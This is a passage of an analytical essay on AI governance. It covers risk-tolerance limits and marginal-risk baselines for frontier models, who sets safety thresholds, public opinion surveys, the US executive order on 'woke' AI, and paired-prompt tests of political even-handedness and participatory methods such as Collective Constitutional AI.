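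Roytburg and Miller consider AI safety and AI ethics complementary, and detoxification shows why a developer needs both. Before filtering its training text, a developer should know how many insults the filter would remove and how much harmless African American English it would also remove. If a safety team has the first number, an ethics team has the second, and only the safety team can delay a release, the second number will probably have less influence on the decision, even if everyone agrees that both harms are serious.

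## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

People who agree on which harms to test for can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Estimating a risk is a different task from deciding whether to accept it. A hydrologist can estimate how often a river will rise above a flood wall, but measurements of the river can't determine how often the town should accept a flood. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company, regulator or society is prepared to accept, and some dangerous industries have a published figure for it.

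Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite two examples of risk limits set by regulators. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, operators normally have to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once per billion flight hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, calculate that this equals one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. They stress that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not individual companies, set the limit.

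Suppose engineers estimate the risk from a reactor at 1 in 50,000 per year. Under the UK limits, its owner may run it but has to look for improvements. If another country's regulator set the maximum at 1 in 100,000, the same reactor would have to close there, even if the two regulators agreed on all the facts about it.

The unit of a risk limit matters as well as the number. The aviation limit applies to each hour of flight, so the expected number of disasters doubles if people fly twice as much. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, planes that only just met the limit would have one such failure every ten years on average. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose between limiting the risk from each model and limiting the total. A limit for each model would let the total risk grow with the number of models, while a limit on the total would have to be divided among companies.

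### The risk that capability thresholds leave unstated

AI developers rarely publish figures like these. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths as a severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI doesn't state what probability of such a harm it would accept. xAI names a much smaller disaster, with more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Since neither company gives a probability, outsiders can't tell which accepts more risk. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither term.

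Developers use capability thresholds instead, but models that reach the same threshold can pose very different levels of risk. Suppose a model reaches a threshold because it can guide an amateur through making a particular toxin. Each year 200 people try to use it this way, the developer's safeguards stop 99% of them, and each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a mass poisoning. The risk is then about 1 in 500 per year. If the safeguards stop only 90% of the attempts, it is about 1 in 50. The risk also doubles if twice as many people try, and a test of the model can't detect how many people will.

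Campos and colleagues describe a relationship between the capability level, the standard of the safeguards and the risk tolerance. A developer that chooses the first two has also chosen the third, even if no one has worked it out. An outsider with the right figures could calculate the tolerance, but in practice outsiders don't have them. Stelling and colleagues gave no developer more than 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

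The concealment claim fits this case poorly, because a company can't hide a number it has never calculated, and most developers probably haven't calculated this one. But the people exposed to the risk know as little about it as they would if the company were keeping the number secret.

Still, developers have a good reason not to estimate the risk directly. Each of the three figures in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and if all three were wrong in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that capability thresholds avoid this build-up of uncertainty, but add that such thresholds still contain an implicit risk tolerance.

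Campos and colleagues suggest that, as a short-term compromise, a developer describe a harmful event in words and attach a rough probability to it. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Many people would think 10% far too high, and they can object to it only because someone has written it down.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

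Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline. This is reasonable because if a chatbot's answer about explosives only repeats what is in any good library, withholding it protects almost nobody. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models.

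The choice matters most when a company makes a series of releases. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted disaster is initially 1% per year, and a release passes if it adds no more than one percentage point to that chance.

| Release | Risk per year afterwards | Added to the risk left by the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
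| Third | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 5% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |

All five releases pass if each is compared with the previous release, but only the first passes if each is compared with the starting point. A regulator with a fixed ceiling of 3% would allow two. Under the first rule, the risk rises by five points, although nobody decided that this increase was acceptable.

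Ziosi and colleagues describe this worry as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows undetected. Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could make the total grow exponentially, which would happen if the rule allowed a percentage increase with each release. If each release were 10% riskier than the last, the risk would grow more than tenfold over 25 releases. Raman and colleagues are especially concerned about models that anyone can download, because a company that withdraws a model from its own servers can't recall the downloaded copies.

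The problem in the example comes from combining a moving baseline with permission to add a little risk each time. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good") also uses a moving baseline, but it allows no increase. A new system may not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art, so each improvement makes the standard stricter for the next system.

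Competition makes the problem harder. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI also has a clause about marginal risk, and Meta commits to stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on its list.

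Suppose two companies follow the one-point rule, each treating the other's latest model as the baseline. After the first company adds a point, the second can match it at no marginal risk and then add a point of its own, which gives the first company a new baseline. Both are right that each addition is small, but the total keeps rising. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure for a company that controls only its own models, but a poor one for a government that could set a limit for every company.

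Judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over a baseline, requires a value judgment about which baseline to use. The criterion sounds neutral, perhaps because the calculation is simple subtraction. But a model that is much more dangerous than the tools of 2021 may be no more dangerous than a rival's product from last month, so a company that is free to choose the baseline can often decide whether its model passes.

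### Whom developers and governments consult

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The table gives the results for three criteria about risk tolerance.

| Developer | Describes the outcomes it won't accept | Attaches a probability | Consults the public or seeks regulators' guidance |
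|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even Google DeepMind's 10% score has little to do with the public. The company earned it for saying that it draws on high-quality research and information from industry forums.

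These scores cover only what developers wrote in their frameworks, so a company that consulted people without mentioning it there would still get 0%. The scorers worked for SaferAI, whose staff also devised the approach behind the criteria and helped G42 write its framework. Other scorers might have given some companies 25% where these gave 10%. But the zeros depend less on the scorers' judgment than most of the other results do. They support the part of the dominance claim that concerns companies because, as far as the frameworks show, developers decide how much risk other people will bear without asking them.

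The law largely leaves this decision to developers. They can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a risk framework. But the Code lets each developer set its own criteria for accepting risk, so two signatories could accept very different levels. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which exposes a company with precise commitments to more legal risk than one with a vague framework.

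The European Commission consulted the public before it wrote the AI Act, as Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*. In 2020, 406 citizens answered an online survey, making up about a third of respondents. Only 39% of these citizens agreed that mandatory requirements should be limited to high-risk systems, compared with 55% of businesses, and the Act took the approach that businesses preferred. This is weak evidence that business got its way, because the Commission had already proposed the approach and citizens who volunteer for such surveys may not be typical. When the Commission asked for comments on a more detailed plan, it received seven from citizens.

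Experts mostly don't want companies to set the limits alone. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
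| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The first of these had the lowest rating of all 98 statements. One of the highest (1.54) went to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds.

The experts thought thresholds should draw more on input from academic and research institutions (1.43), civil society organisations (1.28) and AI companies (1.12) than from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public, including affected people, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. The experts may also have been favouring people like themselves, since most worked in universities, government, business or civil society. Nearly half lived in the United States or the United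 Kingdom.

The survey asked whether developers should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, so that reaching a capability means the risk is probably unacceptable. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08). Only about a fifth of the sample worked in the private sector, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the companies that would have to state the accepted risk may be the least keen to do so.

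### What the public would tolerate

Surveys suggest that the public wants AI to be much safer than experts think it is. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that he helped to run. Of these, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support a delay of 50 years. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

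Aviation-level safety is hard to turn into a limit for AI. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Over 75 years, someone who flies once a year has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of dying in a crash, and someone who flies 40 times a year has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The lowest expert estimate that Noetel cites for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% chance would be 8,000 times the first person's risk from flying but only 200 times the second's. Either way, if the experts are even roughly right, AI falls far short of the safety the respondents expect. But the 4,000 in Noetel's title depends on how one makes the comparison.

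The question about delay has different weaknesses. Respondents have to take a 5% risk of catastrophe as given, and many may not believe it. In a text-message survey of 3,543 Australians in October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan found that 25% thought AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. (A catastrophe needn't mean extinction, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable.) As Noetel reports it, the question also includes the benefits of the delay but not its drawbacks, such as medicines arriving ten years late. Leaving out the drawbacks may well make people more willing to support a delay.

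Another question did include benefits, offering a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life in return for a 1% risk of catastrophe. Half of the respondents refused, so at least 44% of the sample must have expected aviation-level safety without rejecting a risk far above it. Some of them may not have thought about it much. Others may expect ordinary products to be very safe but make an exception for an extraordinary one, which is a coherent view.

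Lima and colleagues compared public opinion with the AI Act, which bans some AI systems, imposes requirements on those it classes as high-risk and leaves most others to voluntary standards. They analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each person read one-sentence descriptions of four systems, chosen at random from 48, and rated each system's risk to 13 rights and values, such as health, equality and democracy, from 0 (no risk) to 6 (extreme risk). They then said whether each system "should be banned", "should be regulated in some way" or "should not be regulated".

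The respondents hardly distinguished between the Act's categories. On average they rated the risk as moderate in every category, and the gap between banned systems and minimal-risk ones was never more than 0.7 points. Most wanted regulation in every category, including the minimal-risk one, which contained a system that summarises books. Few wanted bans, even for systems that the Act prohibits, such as one that estimates from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime. Only about one in four chose a ban for the prohibited systems that respondents disliked most.

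Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want minimum standards for all AI systems. That is possible, but the middle answer, regulation "in some way", could mean anything from a warning label to rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. The researchers also left harm out of some descriptions to avoid steering people. For example, the Act prohibits exploiting someone's vulnerability in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. Respondents read only about the use of information such as age or disability, so they were not judging quite the same thing that the Act prohibits. They also had to give 52 risk ratings each, and "moderate" was the midpoint of the scale, so some of the uniformity may reflect boredom.

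People who want to slow AI down can cite the Australian survey, and opponents of bans can cite the European and American one. Neither provides a number that a regulator could write into law, but they are fairly good evidence that many people wouldn't choose the present arrangement, in which developers set their own limits and mostly don't state them.

### Expert discretion and public authority

Uncertainty is the strongest reason to leave decisions about risk to experts or companies. According to Noetel, skilled forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%, while AI researchers and company heads put it at 2% to 25%. If a government set the limit at 5%, AI could be well below or far above it, depending on whose estimate the government used. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They wanted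 risk thresholds to inform decisions about release (1.22) but were neutral (0.00) on a rule that would automatically block any system above the limit.

Another reason is technical knowledge, since only people who understand a model can work out which abilities would make a disaster more likely and which safeguards would hold. Companies may also learn faster if they can revise their rules, and Stelling and colleagues think the current frameworks are better suited to this kind of experimentation than to holding companies to account.

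These are good reasons for experts to estimate the risk, but they don't show that experts should decide how much of it everyone else must accept. A toxicologist's training helps her judge whether a model's instructions would work, but it doesn't give her a better claim than a bus driver to say what chance of a mass poisoning is worth accepting for a more useful chatbot. The instability of survey answers is a reason not to copy a limit from a poll. It doesn't justify leaving the decision to companies, because a public authority can set a limit without copying a poll. The FAA is an expert agency, but it is part of a government that voters can remove.

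Companies also have a stake in where the limit is set, because a developer receives much of the benefit of a release and bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster. It will therefore tend to accept more risk than the public would, even if its staff are honest and careful. It can also change the limit when doing so is convenient. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. xAI's model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

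A company that had to stop at a strict public limit on risk would have an incentive to produce an estimate just below it. The experts were already worried that companies would play down risks to stay under thresholds (1.44). They supported verification by accredited third parties (1.28), although these verifiers would face the same uncertain estimates as the company.

A more serious weakness of public authority, according to some critics of AI policy, is that national-security priorities may weaken safety thresholds. Officials who believe their country is racing a rival count every month of delay as a loss, so a higher risk looks acceptable to them. Secrecy makes it hard for the people who bear that risk to object. If this is right, moving the decision from a company to a defence ministry could raise the accepted risk while making it look more legitimate.

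The argument is plausible, but security priorities can also lead to stricter limits. Developers have capability thresholds in large part because of fears about weapons and cyberattacks. In its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, the Biden administration told federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk". Political change may threaten public limits as much as secrecy does. A 2023 US executive order imposed requirements on companies that trained the largest models. The next administration rescinded it in January 2025, but that change, unlike xAI's revision, followed an election.

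The experts therefore have good reason to dislike leaving thresholds to governments alone, and to dislike leaving them to companies alone even more. The most defensible arrangement is probably for a public body to set a ceiling on the total risk, openly and with affected people involved, perhaps through a citizens' assembly. Independent experts would estimate the risk, and companies would choose how to stay below the ceiling, much as aviation regulators set the limit and manufacturers design the planes. This would also avoid the problem of the five releases, because a competitor's actions wouldn't change the ceiling.

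Because current estimates are so poor, the first ceilings would be rough and would need frequent revision. Until a regulator sets a ceiling, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other dangerous industries. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers 0% for justifying such departures.

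## Tests of political even-handedness

AI developers still mostly set their own limits on risk, but since 2025 the US government has had rules about the political values of the AI models it buys. Officials want those models to be neutral, so they and the developers need a way to test for this.

### The charge from the right

Many American conservatives believe that AI developers build progressive values into their models and call the result safety. *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing*, published by the conservative outlet The Blaze, attributes chatbots' left-wing lean to "leftist organizations with leftist employees" and cites donations that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made to Democrats. When President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in July 2025, he said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive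 order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Like the feminist critique, this charge accuses a powerful group of presenting its own values as neutral. But the two groups of critics want different remedies. Haraway and Harding ask people to be open about their position and to learn from those with less power. The order's supporters want developers to remove the ideology, which they expect will leave the truth.

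The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) gives three examples of the problem. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. This is a real fault, but a poor example of hidden values, because a historical picture with the wrong people in it is a mistake whatever one's politics. The second example is better. A model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races, which someone could defend or attack only by appealing to values. (In the third, a model said a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.)

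There is fairly good evidence that models lean left. In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six of them political questions and counted how many answers gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports the figures.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
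| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Only one of GPT-5.5's answers, or 3% of the total, was purely right-leaning, so the Post probably asked only about 30 questions. The Post also limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side.

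The results don't fit the explanation in The Blaze very well. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on "conservative principles", yet Arya leaned left too. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their output. On trans rights, however, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which matches the public views of its owner, Elon Musk. An owner can apparently steer a model on a topic he cares about, but much of the general lean may have come from training text from outside the company.

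### What the order requires

The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy, and it sets two principles for them. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can therefore comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model, which is closer to Haraway's remedy than the order's language suggests.

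In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget director, Vought (2025), required agencies to write the principles into new contracts and update their procedures by March 2026. Companies must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as one that uses pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) objects that this lets companies evaluate themselves. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

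In late 2026 the order and the guidance are both in force, but agencies apply them differently. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its buyers on 20 October that compliance is mandatory and gave them standard contract language. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

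By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, has dropped the ban on partisan judgments. Its new clause asks only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means. She worries that officials could reject a company by declaring its content ideological.

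### Whether the order takes sides

Critics reply that the order's definition of neutrality is itself partisan. The order names only DEI as a dogma, and it counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI. These terms have political associations, but they also refer to things that researchers can investigate, as in the case of the US care program that underestimated Black patients' needs. A model that explained what went wrong in that program and called it systemic racism might satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle but violate its ideological neutrality principle.

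The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, expects censorship, because agencies will withhold contracts from companies that don't meet the agencies' own definition of neutrality. Brookings, a think tank, asks what being free of DEI would mean in practice. The law firm Baker Botts warned that GSA's draft clause of March 2026, which also named DEI, could conflict with state laws. These laws increasingly require companies to test their systems for demographic bias, and a federal official might treat those tests as prohibited ideology.

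The order's defenders can say that "such as" introduces an example, so right-wing dogmas are prohibited too. They can also point out that Vought repeated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes his wording even-handed on its face. But the order still applies, and it gives officials who must decide what counts as a dogma only one example, from one side. The critics are right about the order's text, but how far they are right about its effects depends on how officials apply it, and there is little public evidence of that yet.

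### A test with paired prompts

A month before Vought issued his guidance, Anthropic published a test of the kind he had in mind. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the results, and *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes the method. The test reverses the politics of a request to see whether the model still helps as much.

1. Staff listed 60 areas of US politics, such as abortion and police reform, and divided them into 150 topics, each with two opposing positions.
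2. They wrote prompts for nine types of task, such as arguing for a position, finding research that supports it or telling a funny story about it. This made 1,350 pairs.
3. The model answers both prompts in a pair.
4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. If it gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%, the pair counts as even-handed.
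5. The model's score is the percentage of even-handed pairs.

The grader also records refusals and how often answers acknowledge the other side. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models. Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 pairs, compared with about 69 for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

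The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* presents the test as a response to pressure from the Trump administration. The administration's order may explain some of the publicity, but Anthropic began training models for even-handedness in early 2024 and reporting on their political bias in February 2025, both before the order.

### The choices inside the test

Every topic counts equally in the score, although people care about some far more than others. A model that is even-handed on 145 topics and lopsided on the other five will score about 97%. But if those five topics attract 40% of users' political questions, users will get even-handed treatment on only 60% of those questions. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public, but that would also be a choice, because it would give less weight to matters that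 concern only a few people.

Each topic has exactly two positions, and the test rewards equally good help with both. This works well for a persuasive essay on the death penalty, but less well when a prompt asks what research supports a position and one side has much more research. A truthful model should then give unequal answers, and the grader, which checks for statistics and expert testimony, may mark it down.

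The test's topics come from American politics. Universal tax-funded health care divides Americans by party, whereas both of Britain's traditional main parties support it. A British version of the test would probably omit that topic and include others that Americans rarely discuss.

Anthropic's model grades both Anthropic's models and their competitors. To check it, staff had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two graders will often agree by luck when most pairs are even-handed. Anthropic also reports a statistic that corrects for this, which was 0.55 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That score implies the graders would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance.

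Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some of the disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only observed that the issue was complex, while Claude required similar substance in both answers. Harding's warning also applies here, because if both graders learned from similar text and share a political assumption, their agreement can't reveal it.

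A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when someone asks for its view. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. Researchers told models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. When the researchers asked the consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT the same question, both declined to choose. Whether these systems are neutral therefore depends partly on whether the tester lets them decline.

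Anthropic discloses most of this. It published the prompts and grading instructions, listed the test's limits and wrote that political bias has no agreed definition. The concealment claim is weak against a test like that, though a buyer who sees only "98.3%" may learn none of it.

### Maximum equal approval

Anthropic's test uses a model to judge what counts as fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) instead proposes asking people on each side of a controversial question whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. They can approve an answer without agreeing with it. Stray's rule, called maximum equal approval, is to choose the answer that the same percentage of each side approves, with that percentage as high as possible. It is a numerical version of Wikipedia's policy that all the main parties to a dispute should be able to recognise their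 views in an article.

Suppose a city is arguing about whether to ban cars from its centre, and a chatbot could give any of four answers.

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 85% | 15% |
| Says only that the issue is complex | 20% | 20% |
| Gives the best case for each side | 60% | 60% |
| Does the same, with more about air quality | 75% | 62% |

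The rule selects the third answer, although more people on both sides approve of the fourth, which strict equality rules out. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. By that standard, the fourth answer could win because its lower approval figure is 62%. This second version seems better, since nobody gains from rejecting an answer that both sides prefer.

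Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. Large studies have found that they don't. One answer treats the evidence as evenly balanced, and 40% of each side approves of it. Another explains why some parents suspect vaccines and how the studies show they are wrong. Of those who accept the studies, 90% approve of this answer, compared with only 30% of those who don't. Both versions of the rule choose the first answer, even though it is misleading.

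Stray's partial reply is that people who care about accuracy will withhold approval from an answer that omits important evidence, and that a believer might accept that an answer describes her view fairly even if it goes on to refute it. The accurate answer would win if enough people did this, but nothing guarantees that they will. Stray would also usually leave out fringe views, such as the belief that the earth is flat, unless the user holds them or a policy depends on them. Because this exclusion depends on how many people a belief matters to, a popular false belief would still be included.

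A better repair would be to discard answers that misstate the evidence and apply the rule to the rest. Someone would have to judge the evidence, and people would dispute some of those judgments. The rule would still be useful for the remaining answers because, as Stray points out, an answer can mislead by selecting and framing facts that are all true.

The rule has a different problem with people who belong to neither side. Suppose supporters of a lithium mine want jobs and opponents want to protect wildlife. An answer that covers both concerns gets 70% approval from each side. It omits that the mine would destroy the burial ground of an Indigenous community that makes up 1% of the region's population, and only 5% of the community's members think it includes their view. Adding the burial ground would bring approval to 65% in all three groups. The rule picks the first answer if the surveyors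 count two sides and the second if they count three.

The rule protects the community only once the surveyors count it, but then it does so as strongly as it protects the two large camps, and far more than a majority vote would. Stray wants to include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and a community this small might not meet either criterion. Stray also thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. Anthropic's test has the same gap, because a model can get full marks without mentioning the burial ground if neither prompt in a pair mentions it.

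### What reversing the sides can show

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because moderate opinions are political positions too. This is a strong objection to the goal of a model without values, but a weak one to a paired test, which compares a model's answers to two requests that differ in their politics and doesn't need a neutral point on the spectrum. A conservative and a progressive who disagree about where the centre lies can run the same pairs, and either can add new ones if the list seems slanted. Even-handedness tested this way is objective in the modest sense that the procedure is fixed.

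Stray's rule also rests on a value, the equal dignity of people who disagree, though it doesn't assume that their opinions are equally good. Stray writes that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free." Conservatives and feminists can both accept the principle of equal dignity while disagreeing about almost everything else, so they can use it to argue about a particular answer.

The same check can be applied to the government's rules. If the order had banned "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism", its supporters would probably not have called it neutral. Vought's wording passes this check because it names no dogma. According to Baker Botts, GSA's March draft allowed officials to keep their benchmarks secret, so nobody outside the government could have checked the tests.

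The main remaining dispute is over when two requests are equivalent. The model that celebrated every race's achievements except those of white people fails a paired test. Its developer might answer that the requests aren't equivalent, because history books already cover white people's achievements extensively. Stray accepts that treating groups alike can be unjust when their power is very unequal, so the developer could be right. But users can see from a failed pair which difference in treatment the developer has to justify.

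## Public participation in setting criteria, and the right to contest them

A user who finds a failed pair in a test of political even-handedness can ask the developer to justify it, but the developer doesn't have to reply. Supporters of the remedy claim want the public to have more say than this, both in setting safety criteria and afterwards. They often call this participation, but the term can mean very different amounts of power.

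Suppose the library team wants visitors to help with its chatbot test. If the team asks visitors which harms worry them and then writes the test itself, it is consulting them. If visitors write prompts and vote on the scoring rule, they are helping to write the criterion. They have power over the test only if they can reject or amend it. Visitors who help write it may still lack that power, because the team could leave out all their prompts.

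### Experiments with public input

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a consultation that the American non-profit ran in June 2023. It recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, and asked what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. Participants chose between two statements at a time and could add their own. Of the 136 statements in the final pool, the organisers wrote 92 and participants wrote 44, but all of the top five came from participants. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that result would be about 0.3%. Statements added late may have received fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely. Still, the organisers would probably have missed some concerns if they had only asked people to rank a ready-made list.

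The organisers wanted to learn which risks most needed tests. Participants cared more about oversight, public understanding and governance than about any particular risk, and their top statement was a warning against relying too heavily on something people don't understand. Among the particular risks, misuse ranked first, and advanced AI (a category that includes systems "taking over") ranked above diversity and inclusion. Public participation may therefore not move discrimination up the list of safety risks, at least when the participants are a cross-section of the public.

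OpenAI had agreed in advance to join a discussion with participants, consider the findings and reply. Six took part. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed related work it was already doing. It didn't commit to any particular new test.

Participants had more influence in an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, its constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on them. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and unsuitable suggestions, which left 275 statements.

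The researchers then sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would have scored 0.57, below the cut-off of about 0.72. Even a statement with unanimous support in one group needed about 72% support in the other.

Participants supplied most of the ideas and all of the votes, but the researchers chose the scoring rule and the length of the public's constitution. They kept 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. They trained one model on each constitution and compared the models. The public's constitution applied only to a research model, and Anthropic could decide how much of it to use in Claude.

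Controlling the text of a constitution doesn't give full control over the model, either. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely their model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier work hadn't investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on the company's rules for its models, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model it had told to apply the Spec, and the rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches participants' views, since OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

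OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it did not adopt participants' preferences for allowing tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable up to a point, because someone who judges one answer at a time has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign produced a million of them. But OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure it understood them.

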